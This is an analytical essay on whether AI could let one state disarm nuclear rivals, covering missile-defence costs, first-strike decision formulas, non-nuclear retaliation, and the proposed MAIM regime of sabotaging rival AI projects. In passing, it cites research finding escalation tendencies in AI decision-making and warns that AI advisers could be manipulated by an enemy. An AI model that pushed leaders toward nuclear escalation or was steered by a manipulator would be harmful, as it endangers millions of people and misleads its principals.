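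His more detailed forecast is also less dramatic than his example. An American interceptor cost about $70 million in 2011. He thinks a company like SpaceX could make one for a quarter of that without help from AI, and that AI could lower the price to about $3 million. AI itself would then cut the price by a factor of about six, which is roughly what the companies' accounts could support under generous assumptions. But $3 million is still 30 times the price in his example, and it excludes the silo, which now costs about $21 million, mostly for construction work that he doesn't expect AI to make much cheaper.

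If interceptors cost $3 million each and six are fired at each of a missile's four warheads, stopping one missile would cost $72 million. American long-range missiles cost tens of millions of dollars each, so the two sides' costs might be roughly similar. Good decoys would shift the cost advantage back to the attacker.

The first strike changes this calculation in the attacker's favour. If it destroys 95 per cent of the rival's missiles, the rival has to build 20 for each one it expects to survive. At $1 million per missile, each survivor then costs the rival $20 million, so even a $10 million interceptor could cost less than the missile it stops. But the attacker also has to pay for the weapons that destroy the other 19, and it still has to buy most of its missile defences, while the rival has already paid for its existing missiles.

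### If the rival's costs fall a year later

Pimpale assumes that only the leader's costs fall. Suppose instead that AI cuts the price of the leader's interceptors from $10 million to $100,000, and a year later cuts the price of the rival's missiles from $1 million to $10,000. An interceptor then costs ten times as much as a missile, as it did at the start.

The rival's costs might not fall as far, because a nuclear warhead needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which take large industrial plants to produce. But decoys contain no nuclear material and should benefit from cheap engineering at least as much as interceptors do.

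The leader would also struggle to finish its shield before its rival caught up. Pimpale expects construction to take three to five years, even with substantial help from AI. If the rival gets similar AI after one year, it has two to four years to improve its missiles and decoys before the shield is complete. A cost advantage could therefore be decisive if it lasted several years, but a one-year lead would leave the United States or China with an unfinished shield.

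### Why interceptors in space have to be so numerous

An interceptor in orbit could hit a missile in the first three to five minutes of flight, while its engine is still burning. The missile is then easy to see and hasn't yet released its warheads and decoys, so one hit can destroy them all. But an interceptor in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes and spends nearly all that time too far from any particular launch site to hit a missile in time.

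The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) that a missile shield of the kind President Trump ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. CBO's design includes 7,800 interceptors in space, which could engage only ten missiles at once, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. The United States would need 20 interceptors in position to have two shots at each of ten missiles, so about 390 must be in orbit for each one in the right place.

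Pimpale thinks AI could make a much larger constellation of interceptors affordable. If stopping one missile took 10,000 interceptors, his illustrative number, stopping ten fired from the same place would take 100,000.

| | CBO | Pimpale, with help from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptors in orbit | 7,800 | 100,000 |
| Missiles they could engage | 10 | 10 |
| Price to launch a kilogram | $500 | $100 |
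| Cost of each interceptor in orbit | $22 million | about $200,000 |
| Total cost | $743 billion over 20 years | about $20 billion to build |

The two totals differ mainly because Pimpale's interceptors are about 110 times cheaper. Cheaper rockets explain little of this, since launches make up less than 5 per cent of CBO's total. Pimpale starts from a 1988 estimate for Brilliant Pebbles, an American plan for interceptors in space, of about $0.9 million to $1.5 million each in today's money. He assumes that AI and mass production would reduce the price to about $100,000, plus another $100,000 for launch. The United States cancelled Brilliant Pebbles before deploying any, so even his starting estimate is untested.

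His total also leaves out replacements. CBO expects each interceptor to last about five years, because the thin air at that height gradually drags it down. To keep 100,000 in orbit, the United States would have to launch 20,000 a year, which would cost $4 billion at Pimpale's prices.

Submarines are a particular problem for this kind of defence, as Pimpale acknowledges, because a submarine can fire about one missile a minute from the same place and each interceptor works only once. By his ratio, stopping all 16 missiles from one Russian submarine would take 160,000 interceptors and cost $32 billion, or $2 billion per missile. The cost-exchange ratio is terrible, but if the rival has only one submarine left and no time to build another, the leader only needs to be able to afford the total, and the United States spends more than $800 billion a year on defence.

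### Golden Dome in late 2026

The United States is already trying to build a national missile shield, Golden Dome. Trump ordered it in 2025 to protect against every kind of missile attack, but its first stage, due by 2028, has much narrower aims. According to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*, it should deter a limited attack by a rogue state or a "decapitation" strike on America's leaders, mostly with equipment the military already owns. A second stage, due in 2035, would add technology that isn't ready yet, including laser-like weapons. If the first stage works, it will protect America's ability to order retaliation, which is quite different from stopping a rival's surviving missiles after an American first strike.

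General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, expects it to cost about $185 billion through 2035. NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reports that he told Congress outside analysts multiply the cost of old systems to get "really large numbers". CBO says the government hasn't published enough about the programme's design to allow a direct comparison. But Guetlein has conceded that interceptors in space might be too expensive to include, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026). A shield without them could be cheaper, but it would lack the part Pimpale relies on most to stop a submarine's missiles.

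In April 2026 the US Space Force announced prototype contracts with 12 companies, worth up to $3.2 billion in total. The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО* reports, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, that the Space Force has since dropped several of them from parts of the competition after poor results in the first round of tests. SpaceX lost its place in the contest for software to control the interceptors, though it still works on other parts of Golden Dome. Firefly, one of the two companies on which Pimpale bases his cost argument, is out of the contest for technology to launch interceptors from spacecraft. Early failures like these are normal in such a programme.

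Money and politics could also delay the shield. Congress had provided about $22.9 billion by April, and Trump has asked for another $18 billion for the 2027 fiscal year. In November the programme's deputy director said that the work was running on the previous year's money, so a stopgap federal budget wasn't slowing it, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). But Waterman (2026) reports in *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency* that, according to the former official, a later government could abandon the shield because of its cost and its close association with Trump.

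Guetlein told senators in April that firing multimillion-dollar interceptors at much cheaper weapons can't work for long. Iran's attacks on its Gulf neighbours in 2026 illustrate the problem. Its drones hit data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, although both countries have American Patriot interceptors. The hits alone don't show whether the defenders were short of interceptors, were saving them for missiles or missed. But an interceptor fired at a drone can't be used against a missile, so an enemy with plenty of drones can run down the defenders' supply. Intercontinental missiles require different interceptors, of which the United States has only 44.

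### A shield that the rival can watch going up

Pimpale's plan works best as a surprise attack in peacetime, yet he admits that nobody could disguise large fields of interceptors or a huge constellation in space. A rival that watched three to five years of construction would have good reason to keep its forces dispersed and prepare to launch on warning. More weapons would then survive the first strike, and the shield would have to stop more missiles than its builders had planned for.

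The rival could also choose weapons that avoid missile defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone meant to carry a nuclear warhead to an enemy coast. Winter-Levy cites it as a reason even perfect missile defence might not prevent retaliation. Pimpale doubts that Poseidon works and thinks a first strike would destroy most of the submarines that carry it. He is probably right that Poseidon adds little to Russia's forces now, but a country that expected its missiles to become useless would have several years to develop an alternative.

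CBO concludes that Russia and China could overwhelm the $1.2 trillion shield it analyzed with the nuclear forces they already have. Pimpale agrees that a shield couldn't plausibly stop an intact arsenal. He thinks it could stop a few dozen warheads, so the first strike would have to destroy nearly everything else, including almost every submarine at sea.

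## Retaliation and the decision to strike

Even a state with cheap satellites, accurate missiles and space-based missile defenses would run some risk of nuclear weapons reaching its cities. Its leader would have to decide whether to take that risk. Better AI would inform the decision but would not make it purely technical.

### What a leader would have to believe

To order a disarming strike, a leader must believe that the AI has found nearly every enemy weapon, that the rival has no hidden countermeasure, and that a huge attack will work the first time anyone tries it. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the leader would be launching hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons based on that belief. Lalwani imagines officials telling a president that an AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might doubt the claim, or believe it and still refuse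 to risk the country on it. Certainty about the locations would also require ruling out every deception, and the rival could use AI to deceive.

Leaders can also be too confident. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI as they count missiles or aircraft, so two states may both expect to win the same war. One may not know that its rival has already broken into its networks. Brundage, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, adds that Cold War deterrence became fairly stable only after years of theory and diplomacy, whereas AI could transform the situation within weeks or months. Leaders who think an opportunity is about to disappear may accept evidence they would otherwise check.

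AI advisers might not make leaders more cautious. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) cite research that found worrying tendencies towards nuclear escalation in AI decision-making. They also warn that an enemy could manipulate such systems.

Bostrom distinguished having a decisive advantage from being willing to use it. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, thinks willingness should be part of the definition, because a weapon gives no decisive advantage if its owner would never use it. By that standard, the same weapons could give a decisive advantage to a reckless dictator but not to a democracy. Deterrence fails if the attacker believes that the rival's leaders would not retaliate, or if the attacker doesn't care what happens to its own people.

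### Unacceptable damage

Damage is unacceptable if the prospect of it stops a leader from acting. To threaten the Soviet Union with such damage, US Defense Department officials judged in the 1960s that American forces should be able to destroy 20 to 25 per cent of its population and half of its industry after absorbing an attack, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. They estimated that 100 one-megaton warheads would kill about 37 million people, or 15 per cent of the population, and destroy 59 per cent of industry. Another 100 would raise those shares to only 21 and 72 per cent, because the first warheads would already have hit the largest cities.

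These were estimates of what would certainly deter Moscow, but much less might have been enough. American leaders also had to judge how much damage they could accept. According to the National Security Archive (2018), General Leon Johnson told President Kennedy in 1963 that there was "no way, no matter what we do, to avoid unacceptable damage" in a nuclear war. Yet a pre-emptive strike stayed in the American war plan, partly because planners still hoped to reduce the damage.

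The attacker's allies may suffer more from retaliation than the attacker. A 1961 American estimate put deaths in the United States from surviving Soviet weapons at up to 9 million, and perhaps a quarter of that if the Soviets aimed badly and Americans evacuated their cities in time. But the surviving shorter-range weapons could have killed about 35 million people in western Europe. China today has shorter-range missiles that can reach Japan and Guam, so a strike that protected the American mainland might still be catastrophic for America's allies.

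If a strike destroyed 95 per cent of Russia's roughly 1,800 deployed warheads, 90 would survive. The same success rate against China's total of about 620 would leave 31. Most of these warheads are smaller than the one-megaton weapons in the old estimates, but they could still kill millions of people. According to a summary posted by 80000_Hours, Winter-Levy and Lalwani therefore think most leaders would not attempt such a strike.

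Nuclear strategists disagree about the value of destroying most, but not all, of an enemy's arsenal. Winter-Levy says most academics think that destroying 90 per cent achieves little if the rest can devastate the attacker. American governments have long pursued "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is far less disastrous than losing 20. Both views are reasonable. The prospect of losing even two cities would deter most leaders from starting a war they could avoid, but a leader who thought nuclear war was coming anyway might strike first to limit the losses.

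### The first-strike threshold

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, expresses the decision as a formula. Let V be the value of winning, π the chance that a first strike disarms the rival, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of acting. The expected value of striking is

πV − (1 − π)D − I.

Waiting preserves the status quo, which Tan values at about zero. Striking is therefore worthwhile only if V is greater than

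(I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π.

The table gives this threshold for I = 1. All the values are in the same arbitrary units.

| Chance of disarming the rival | Threshold if D = 100 | Threshold if D = 1,000 | Threshold if D = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 102 | 1,002 | 10,002 |
| 90% | 12 | 112 | 1,112 |
| 95% | 6.3 | 54 | 527 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 11 | 102 |
| 99.9% | 1.1 | 2.0 | 11 |

With D at 1,000, raising the chance of success from 95 to 99 per cent cuts the threshold from 54 to 11. Better AI could therefore make a strike much more tempting even if it improved the odds by only four percentage points. At 95 per cent, the prize must be worth at least about 5 per cent of the damage, and a leader who expected to rule the world might think it was. The formula therefore doesn't prove that a 95 per cent chance is too low to justify a strike.

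A 95 per cent chance of disarming the rival completely is much better than a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher. If the rival has 100 launchers and the attacks on them succeed or fail independently, a 95 per cent chance against each gives only a 0.6 per cent chance of destroying them all, which raises the threshold to about 168,000. This overstates the deterrent effect, since Tan's formula counts the full damage D even if only one missile survives. But a leader should still ask whether an adviser's "95 per cent" refers to each launcher or to the whole arsenal.

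A leader's doubt about the AI's estimate also raises the threshold. Suppose an AI estimates that the strike has a 99 per cent chance of success, but the leader thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the AI has missed something that would make it fail. The overall chance of success is then 89 per cent, and the threshold rises from 11 to 123. Some doubt of this kind will always remain if the strike cannot be rehearsed.

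Fear of waiting lowers the threshold for striking, whether or not the fear is justified. If the leader expects to lose 20 by waiting, perhaps because the rival is catching up and may one day strike first, the threshold at a 95 per cent chance of success falls from 54 to 33. Raising the chance of success to 97 per cent would have about the same effect.

### Whether an AGI race lacks this brake

In the nuclear formula, a larger D makes a first strike less attractive. Tan argues that no such brake exists in a race to AGI. There, D is the damage from a global disaster caused by an AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, and π is the chance that the AI is safe. The disaster would hurt both states, whichever of them caused it. If the follower gets a share S of the prize, the expected payoffs are

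leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The term with D is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is greater than

I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π).

This threshold is 1.05 if the follower gets nothing, I is 1 and the AI has a 95 per cent chance of being safe, and it stays the same however bad the disaster would be. If D is 1,000, deploying the AI has a positive expected value only when V is above 54. When V is between 1.05 and 54, each state would expect to lose by deploying, but would expect to lose more by letting its rival deploy first. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

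The result depends on two assumptions. One is that the rival will deploy anyway, so a state can't avoid the disaster by holding back. The other is that S is close to zero because AGI gives the winner complete dominance and leaves the loser without a credible second strike. Whether AI can do that is disputed. Goldstein and Salib point out that nuclear missiles can operate on technology that engineers of the 1950s would recognise, and that the weapons are not networked. A state with inferior AI could therefore still launch them. It might also threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory to cause a nuclear winter, which no missile shield could prevent. This threat would be extraordinarily dangerous and perhaps not believable, but it requires no advanced technology.

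Tan proposes sharing the prize with the loser, which in this example works fully only if the shares are nearly equal. With S at 0.3 the threshold rises from 1.05 to 2.6, and with S at 0.4 to 5.3. As S approaches 0.5 it rises without limit, and the suicide region disappears. Retaliation also raises the threshold, because it hurts only the leader and so doesn't cancel. Tan uses the same reasoning to propose that whoever deploys an unsafe AI should pay a penalty. Suppose the winner of the race uses its AGI to attack, with a 5 per cent chance of retaliation that costs it 1,000. If S is zero, the threshold becomes

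(1 + 0.05 × 1,000) ÷ 0.95,

or 54, the same as in the nuclear case.

The threat of nuclear retaliation discourages states from attacking with AGI, though probably not from building it. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. If so, Tan may be right that nuclear weapons do little to slow the race to build AGI, but the winner would still have to fear nuclear retaliation if it tried to conquer anyone.

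### Retaliation without nuclear weapons

A state that has lost its data centres could retaliate without resorting to nuclear war, by attacking the things the leader's AI depends on.

| Target | What the leader would lose | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Computing power | Other sites can take over some of the work |
| Power supply | The use of undamaged chips | Some sites have their own generators |
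| Satellites | Communications, warning and the tracking of missile launchers | Large constellations can lose many satellites and still work |
| Undersea cables | Fast links to users and data centres abroad | Traffic can take other routes while ships make repairs |
| Chip factories | Future chips | The leader keeps those it already has |

China could hit American data centres through sabotage or cyberattacks, but its known conventional missiles can't reach most of the American mainland. They can reach Taiwan and South Korea, where TSMC and Samsung help produce the hardware for American AI, as Brundage notes. But attacking their factories there would bring other countries into the war and damage China's own trade.

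The state that relies most on AI may lose most in such an exchange. Suppose computing power supports 40 per cent of the leader's economy and 10 per cent of its rival's. If both lose half their computing power and output falls in proportion, the leader loses 20 per cent of its economy and the rival 5 per cent. The loss would also disrupt logistics, hospitals and military planning in a country that had handed them to AI.

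The leader might still end up further ahead after retaliation. American companies own at least 14 million H100-equivalents, and there are about 1.8 million inside China. If the United States lost half of its chips and China lost 80 per cent, the American advantage would grow from about 8:1 to 19:1. Non-nuclear retaliation is therefore a weaker deterrent to a leader who cares only about staying ahead than to one who fears the economic damage. Attacks on chip factories also take effect slowly, so they would do little to deter a leader who expected to win within weeks.

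The victim of a strike on compute alone would still have its nuclear weapons, which it could launch without data centres. Rendall and colleagues compare the situation to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. They think a state might take a similar risk if it believed its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. A government might also take that risk if it saw the loss of its data centres as the first stage of its own disarmament.

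States don't always carry out such threats. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* points out that Russia had long said a conventional attack on its strategic forces could provoke a nuclear response, but Ukraine's drone attack on its bombers did not provoke one. The essay's conclusion that nuclear deterrence is not working goes too far, because Ukraine could not disarm Russia, so Russia could safely hold back. A state that expected to be defenceless within months would have less reason to wait.

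### Power and resolve

If neither side can disarm the other, greater strength doesn't decide who gives way. Winter-Levy explains that, for the nuclear theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, confrontations between nuclear states depend less on the balance of power than on a "balance of nerves". The state that cares more about the outcome will accept a higher risk of war. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, yet the United States has limited influence over issues that matter greatly to Moscow. The United States and South Korea together are about 1,000 times as rich as North Korea and still can't make it give up what it considers vital.

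Suppose a state can either concede something worth s or stand firm and accept a probability p of a war in which it would lose D. Standing firm is better as long as p is less than s ÷ D. If each side would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, and the disputed issue is worth 200 to the defender and 50 to the challenger, the defender will accept a risk of up to 20 per cent and the challenger up to 5 per cent. Doubling the challenger's wealth doesn't change either limit.

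If AI helped the challenger find enough weapons and intercept enough missiles to reduce its own expected loss to 200, the challenger would accept a risk of war of up to 25 per cent, and the defender might give way. This is the best argument for taking an imperfect disarming capability seriously. It is weaker when vital interests are at stake, because a government that values its survival at 1,000 will accept any risk of war before it surrenders.

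Success on the battlefield could also make a nuclear crisis more likely. Lieber and Press argued in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending. According to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, they now warn that conventional wars are increasing the danger of "coercive nuclear escalation", in which a state uses nuclear threats or attacks to make its enemy stop. A state whose army was collapsing under AI-directed attacks would have a strong reason to try this.

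### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945, when it tested its first, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. Dialogue Review describes how Americans seriously discussed using this monopoly to dominate the world by building up the arsenal, issuing threats and striking first if the threats failed.

For most of those four years, the arsenal was too small for that. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and about 170 in 1949. A 1948 war plan called for dropping about 50 bombs on 20 Soviet cities, which would have used up the whole stockpile. In May 1949 a military committee examined a larger plan to attack 70 cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by itself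 make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into western Europe.

The forum post *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* guesses that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons was decisive and a two-year lead would not have been. The size of the American arsenal gives some support to the two-year guess. After two years, the United States had 13 bombs. It had more than 100 for only about the last year of its monopoly, and even then its own committee didn't expect them to win a war alone. But the American advantage outlasted the first Soviet test, because the Soviet Union needed several more years to build a large arsenal and bombers that could reach the United States.

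Some senior officers wanted to use that time to wage a preventive war, but Pimpale writes that their proposals never got beyond a planning exercise. In 1950 the US Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he publicly advocated bombing Soviet nuclear sites. President Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, objected to the number of people a nuclear war would kill, saying there "just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets".

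Winter-Levy gives political reasons for American restraint. Leaders thought the public would not tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, and they did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor. In 1946 the government instead proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under international control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the plan's supporters wanted to reduce the danger of nuclear technology without giving up its benefits. The Soviet Union rejected the plan.

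It's hard to tell how much of the restraint was moral and how much was due to the shortage of bombs. The early 1950s are the better test, since the United States then had many more bombs and the Soviet Union could do little to retaliate against American cities. No president ordered an attack even then, which suggests that military opportunity alone was not enough to make the United States attack. The monopoly also gave the United States less influence than one might expect. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when it had no atomic bomb.

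The comparison with AI fails in several ways. The Modern War Institute points out that Hiroshima showed everyone the power of the atomic bomb, whereas the effects of very capable AI may take years to spread through a country's economy and armed forces. Governments controlled nuclear research, while private companies lead in AI and often publish models that anyone can use. A lead in AI is therefore less likely to be a monopoly, and whoever holds it may not know how large it is or when it will end.

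China and Russia can answer a nuclear attack in kind, which the Soviet Union could not do before 1949. An American president considering a disarming strike today would face a danger that Truman did not, so the restraint of the 1940s should be easier to repeat. However, AI might also give a president a way to disarm the enemy without destroying its cities, an option Truman lacked.

### If a disarming strike became less deadly

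Pimpale thinks that very accurate, low-yield weapons could weaken the taboo against nuclear use. During the Cold War, leaders expected even a perfect disarming strike to kill tens of millions of people through radioactive fallout. He argues that a death toll in the tens of thousands would be within the range of wars that states are willing to start.

In Tan's formula, accurate weapons reduce I, the cost of acting, if that cost includes the moral and political consequences of killing many people. Suppose they cut I from 50 to 1 while D stays at 1,000.

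| Chance of disarming the rival | Threshold if I = 50 | Threshold if I = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 105 | 54 |
| 99% | 61 | 11 |
| 99.9% | 51 | 2 |

If a strike has a 95 per cent chance of success, fear of retaliation still keeps the threshold for launching it fairly high. At 99.9 per cent, nearly all the restraint comes from the taboo against using nuclear weapons, so losing that taboo would be most dangerous when a strike was almost certain to work. Leaders with accurate weapons may also be tempted to start smaller attacks that they expect to control. But even a low-yield strike would be a nuclear attack on a nuclear power, and its victims would have no reason to limit their response.

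Pimpale also argues that a state able to disarm its rivals could gain enormous leverage without firing anything, because it could credibly threaten to win almost any war. This is plausible if the rival can't escape the threat. A satellite network that tracked every launcher for years would be hard to ignore, and *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that states usually need a very long time to change the systems their deterrents depend on.

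Threatening a disarming strike, however, could make the strike less likely to succeed. In his essay on decisive advantage, Pimpale distinguishes capabilities that work even when everyone knows about them from those that work only in secret. A disarming strike depends partly on surprise, but to coerce the rival, the leader must convince it that its weapons are vulnerable. The rival then has a strong reason to disperse them and prepare to launch on warning. A leader who wants to exploit the threat for years therefore needs a capability that still works after the rival has taken these precautions.

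## How threats against AI projects differ from nuclear deterrence

A state that falls behind in AI can act before its rival turns the lead into weapons. It can steal the rival's models, speed up its own research, offer to negotiate, or attack the rival's AI projects. Its choice depends largely on what its government expects to happen if it does nothing.

### What would tempt a state to attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask when the prospect of AGI, which they define as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, might lead a state to launch a preventive attack. Their framework has four variables, as quoted in Import AI, a newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic: the shift in the balance of power that leaders expect, how well different kinds of attack would work, the costs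 of those attacks, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. They conclude that the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and lasting gains for whoever gets AGI first.

A simple sum shows how the four variables work together. An attack is worthwhile for the follower if

r × L > e × W,

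where r is how much the attack lowers the chance that the leader will come to dominate the follower, L is the loss from being dominated, e is the extra chance of a major war that the attack creates, and W is the loss in such a war.

Suppose a follower would lose 500 (L) if it were dominated and 1,000 (W) if there were a war. It sees a 50 per cent chance of being dominated and expects covert sabotage to cut that to 40 per cent, which would reduce its expected loss by 50. If the sabotage raises the chance of war by three percentage points, it adds an expected loss of 30, so it is worthwhile. A more sceptical follower sees only a 10 per cent chance of being dominated and expects the same sabotage to cut that to 8 per cent. This would reduce its expected loss by only 10, which is less than the 30 added by the risk of war, so it should leave the project alone.

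A missile strike that adds 20 percentage points to the chance of war carries an expected loss of 200, so to be worthwhile it would have to lower the chance of domination by more than 40 points. If leaders already see a 15 per cent chance of war and think the strike would raise it to 20 per cent, only the extra five points count, and the expected loss falls to 50. The fourth variable therefore matters a great deal, because leaders who expect to have to fight eventually have much less reason to hold back.

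Burdette and Demelash consider war unlikely in absolute terms, but find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The study's published version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings. The second is surprising because most of the debate about sabotage concerns a follower attacking the leader. One possible explanation is that a state with AGI already knows what the technology can do and may have new weapons that make an attack easier, whereas a follower would be risking war based on a forecast.

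*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises about the aftermath of an AGI breakthrough. Participants who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal processes. Because nobody risks a real war in an exercise, these preferences are weak evidence of what a president would do, but they do suggest what advice a president might hear.

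Warning leaders about powerful AI could be dangerous if belief in it makes attacks more likely. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, describes this as a trap for people who work on AI policy. They can either inform governments fully or say little and hope the machines bring stability when they arrive.

### How MAIM is supposed to work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think states can turn the temptation to attack into a form of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They predict that states will threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that looks like a bid for dominance, and they recommend that governments accept this arrangement and make it more stable. Wildeford and Delaney criticize the paper for not clearly separating the prediction from the recommendation, which need separate arguments because states may well sabotage one another's projects without making anyone safer.

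The process starts when one state's AI project begins to frighten another state. The second state may fear that the first will use superintelligence to dominate it or will lose control of the AI. Loss of control would also endanger the first state's allies, so they might want the project to stop too.

A bid for dominance is what triggers a threat against an AI project. The clearest example is what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. Ordinary research in which people use AI tools doesn't count.

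The threatened state then climbs an escalation ladder. It starts with covert sabotage, then turns to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and may finally attack targets unrelated to AI. Starting with sabotage gives the other side a chance to back down. Delaney adds more extreme options, including assassinating AI researchers and detonating nuclear weapons high above the United States to destroy electronics nationwide. He thinks China would be far less likely to use these than cyberattacks.

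*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the proposal and lists measures meant to keep it stable. States would explain their escalation ladders, discuss which projects they consider intolerable, and let others verify what their data centres are doing. They would also avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals suspected them of preparing a bid for dominance. The original paper also recommends building data centres in remote areas, where an attack would kill fewer people.

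MAIM and the Rideout strategy that Frelinger and Mueller recommend both aim for stability, but in opposite ways. Under MAIM, a state deliberately leaves valuable machines exposed to reassure its rival, whereas Rideout relies on the state's ability to recover to discourage an attack. A government could partly combine them, for example by stockpiling transformers while still admitting inspectors, but full resilience would remove the threat on which MAIM depends.

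Hendrycks and Khoja don't expect MAIM to last as long as nuclear deterrence has. They hope it would hold for some years, until states could move to a more stable system based on verification. Delaney estimates a roughly 25 per cent chance that MAIM achieves an even more modest goal, slowing AI development by at least six months.

### Whether rivals can see what is happening

A state has to notice a bid for dominance before it can sabotage it. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that states could reliably notice one. They can track chips and data centres, but better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may matter just as much and are much harder to see from outside. Progress may also come in sudden jumps at any of a dozen or more laboratories.

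The United States and China face different obstacles in monitoring each other's AI projects. Arnold thinks poor security makes American laboratories easier for China to spy on. Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate, but Chinese companies publish many of their models, which tells the United States a lot about those models. Both governments could also spread false information to make their projects look less advanced. An intelligence service that steals documents to measure a rival's progress will also obtain secrets that help its own side catch up, so the rival may treat monitoring as theft.

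A state could miss a real bid for dominance, or it could sabotage a harmless project, such as a national cloud service that a rival was stockpiling chips for. If real bids are rare, false alarms could easily outnumber them. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that a rival makes a real bid by starting recursive self-improvement. Suppose also that the state's intelligence agencies would detect a real bid 90 per cent of the time, but would raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. Only about a third of their alarms would then be real. If inspections reduced the false alarm rate to 1 per cent, more than four-fifths would be real.

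Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a problem in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. A frightened state that can't see what its rival is doing may attack early, and MAIM at least includes inspections to reduce the confusion. They are right that abandoning MAIM wouldn't remove the fear. But the threat of sabotage gives the leader a stronger reason to hide its project, so MAIM may reduce visibility before any inspections begin.

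David Abecassis raises a related problem in *Refining MAIM*, an essay from MIRI, an institute that warns about the dangers of superintelligence. The essay gives his own views, not the institute's. A state is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but it needs the information from those inspections to make a precise threat. He thinks it might have to threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI, which looks more like blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to begin with ordinary espionage and move to inspections later. This could work if the early intelligence is good enough to separate dangerous projects from harmless ones, but if two alarms in three are false, the early period could be the most dangerous.

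### Drawing a line across gradual progress

Everyone understands that launching a nuclear attack crosses a red line, but AI research has no such obvious event. Abecassis argues that a good red line must meet three conditions: the rival can't reach the dangerous outcome without crossing it, others can tell when the rival crosses it, and the deterring state can explain it clearly. He doubts that fully automated AI research meets the second condition, because models that get better at ordinary programming also get better at AI research. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it better tools, sometimes in ways they didn't expect.

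The leader could therefore approach the line in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Strategists call this "salami slicing". Amdahl's law, under which the slowest parts of a process limit the whole, makes it especially hard to choose where to draw the line. If AI does a share a of the research in almost no time and people do the rest at their old pace, research speeds up by a factor of

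1 ÷ (1 − a).

If AI automates 50 per cent of research, the research goes twice as fast. At 90 per cent it goes ten times as fast, at 95 per cent 20 times and at 99 per cent 100 times. Going from 90 to 95 per cent would therefore double the pace, though the change would look small to a foreign intelligence service. In practice, limited computing power would reduce these gains somewhat. A rival state that issued threats at 50 per cent would be threatening a project that had sped up only modestly, but if it waited until 95 per cent, it might have little time to respond.

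Hendrycks and Khoja say states can deter rivals without specifying exactly what would trigger a response. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. Laws also influence what people do despite using vague words like "reasonable". Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Russia doesn't know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot one down, but the uncertainty probably makes it more careful.

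These examples show that deterrence can survive some vagueness about the response. But both sides can see an aircraft cross a border or a power grid fail. With automated research, they may disagree about whether anything has happened at all. Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that a state could begin with mild sabotage to warn a rival that it had gone too far. That is more useful here, but the rival would have to recognise the sabotage as a warning and know who was behind it.

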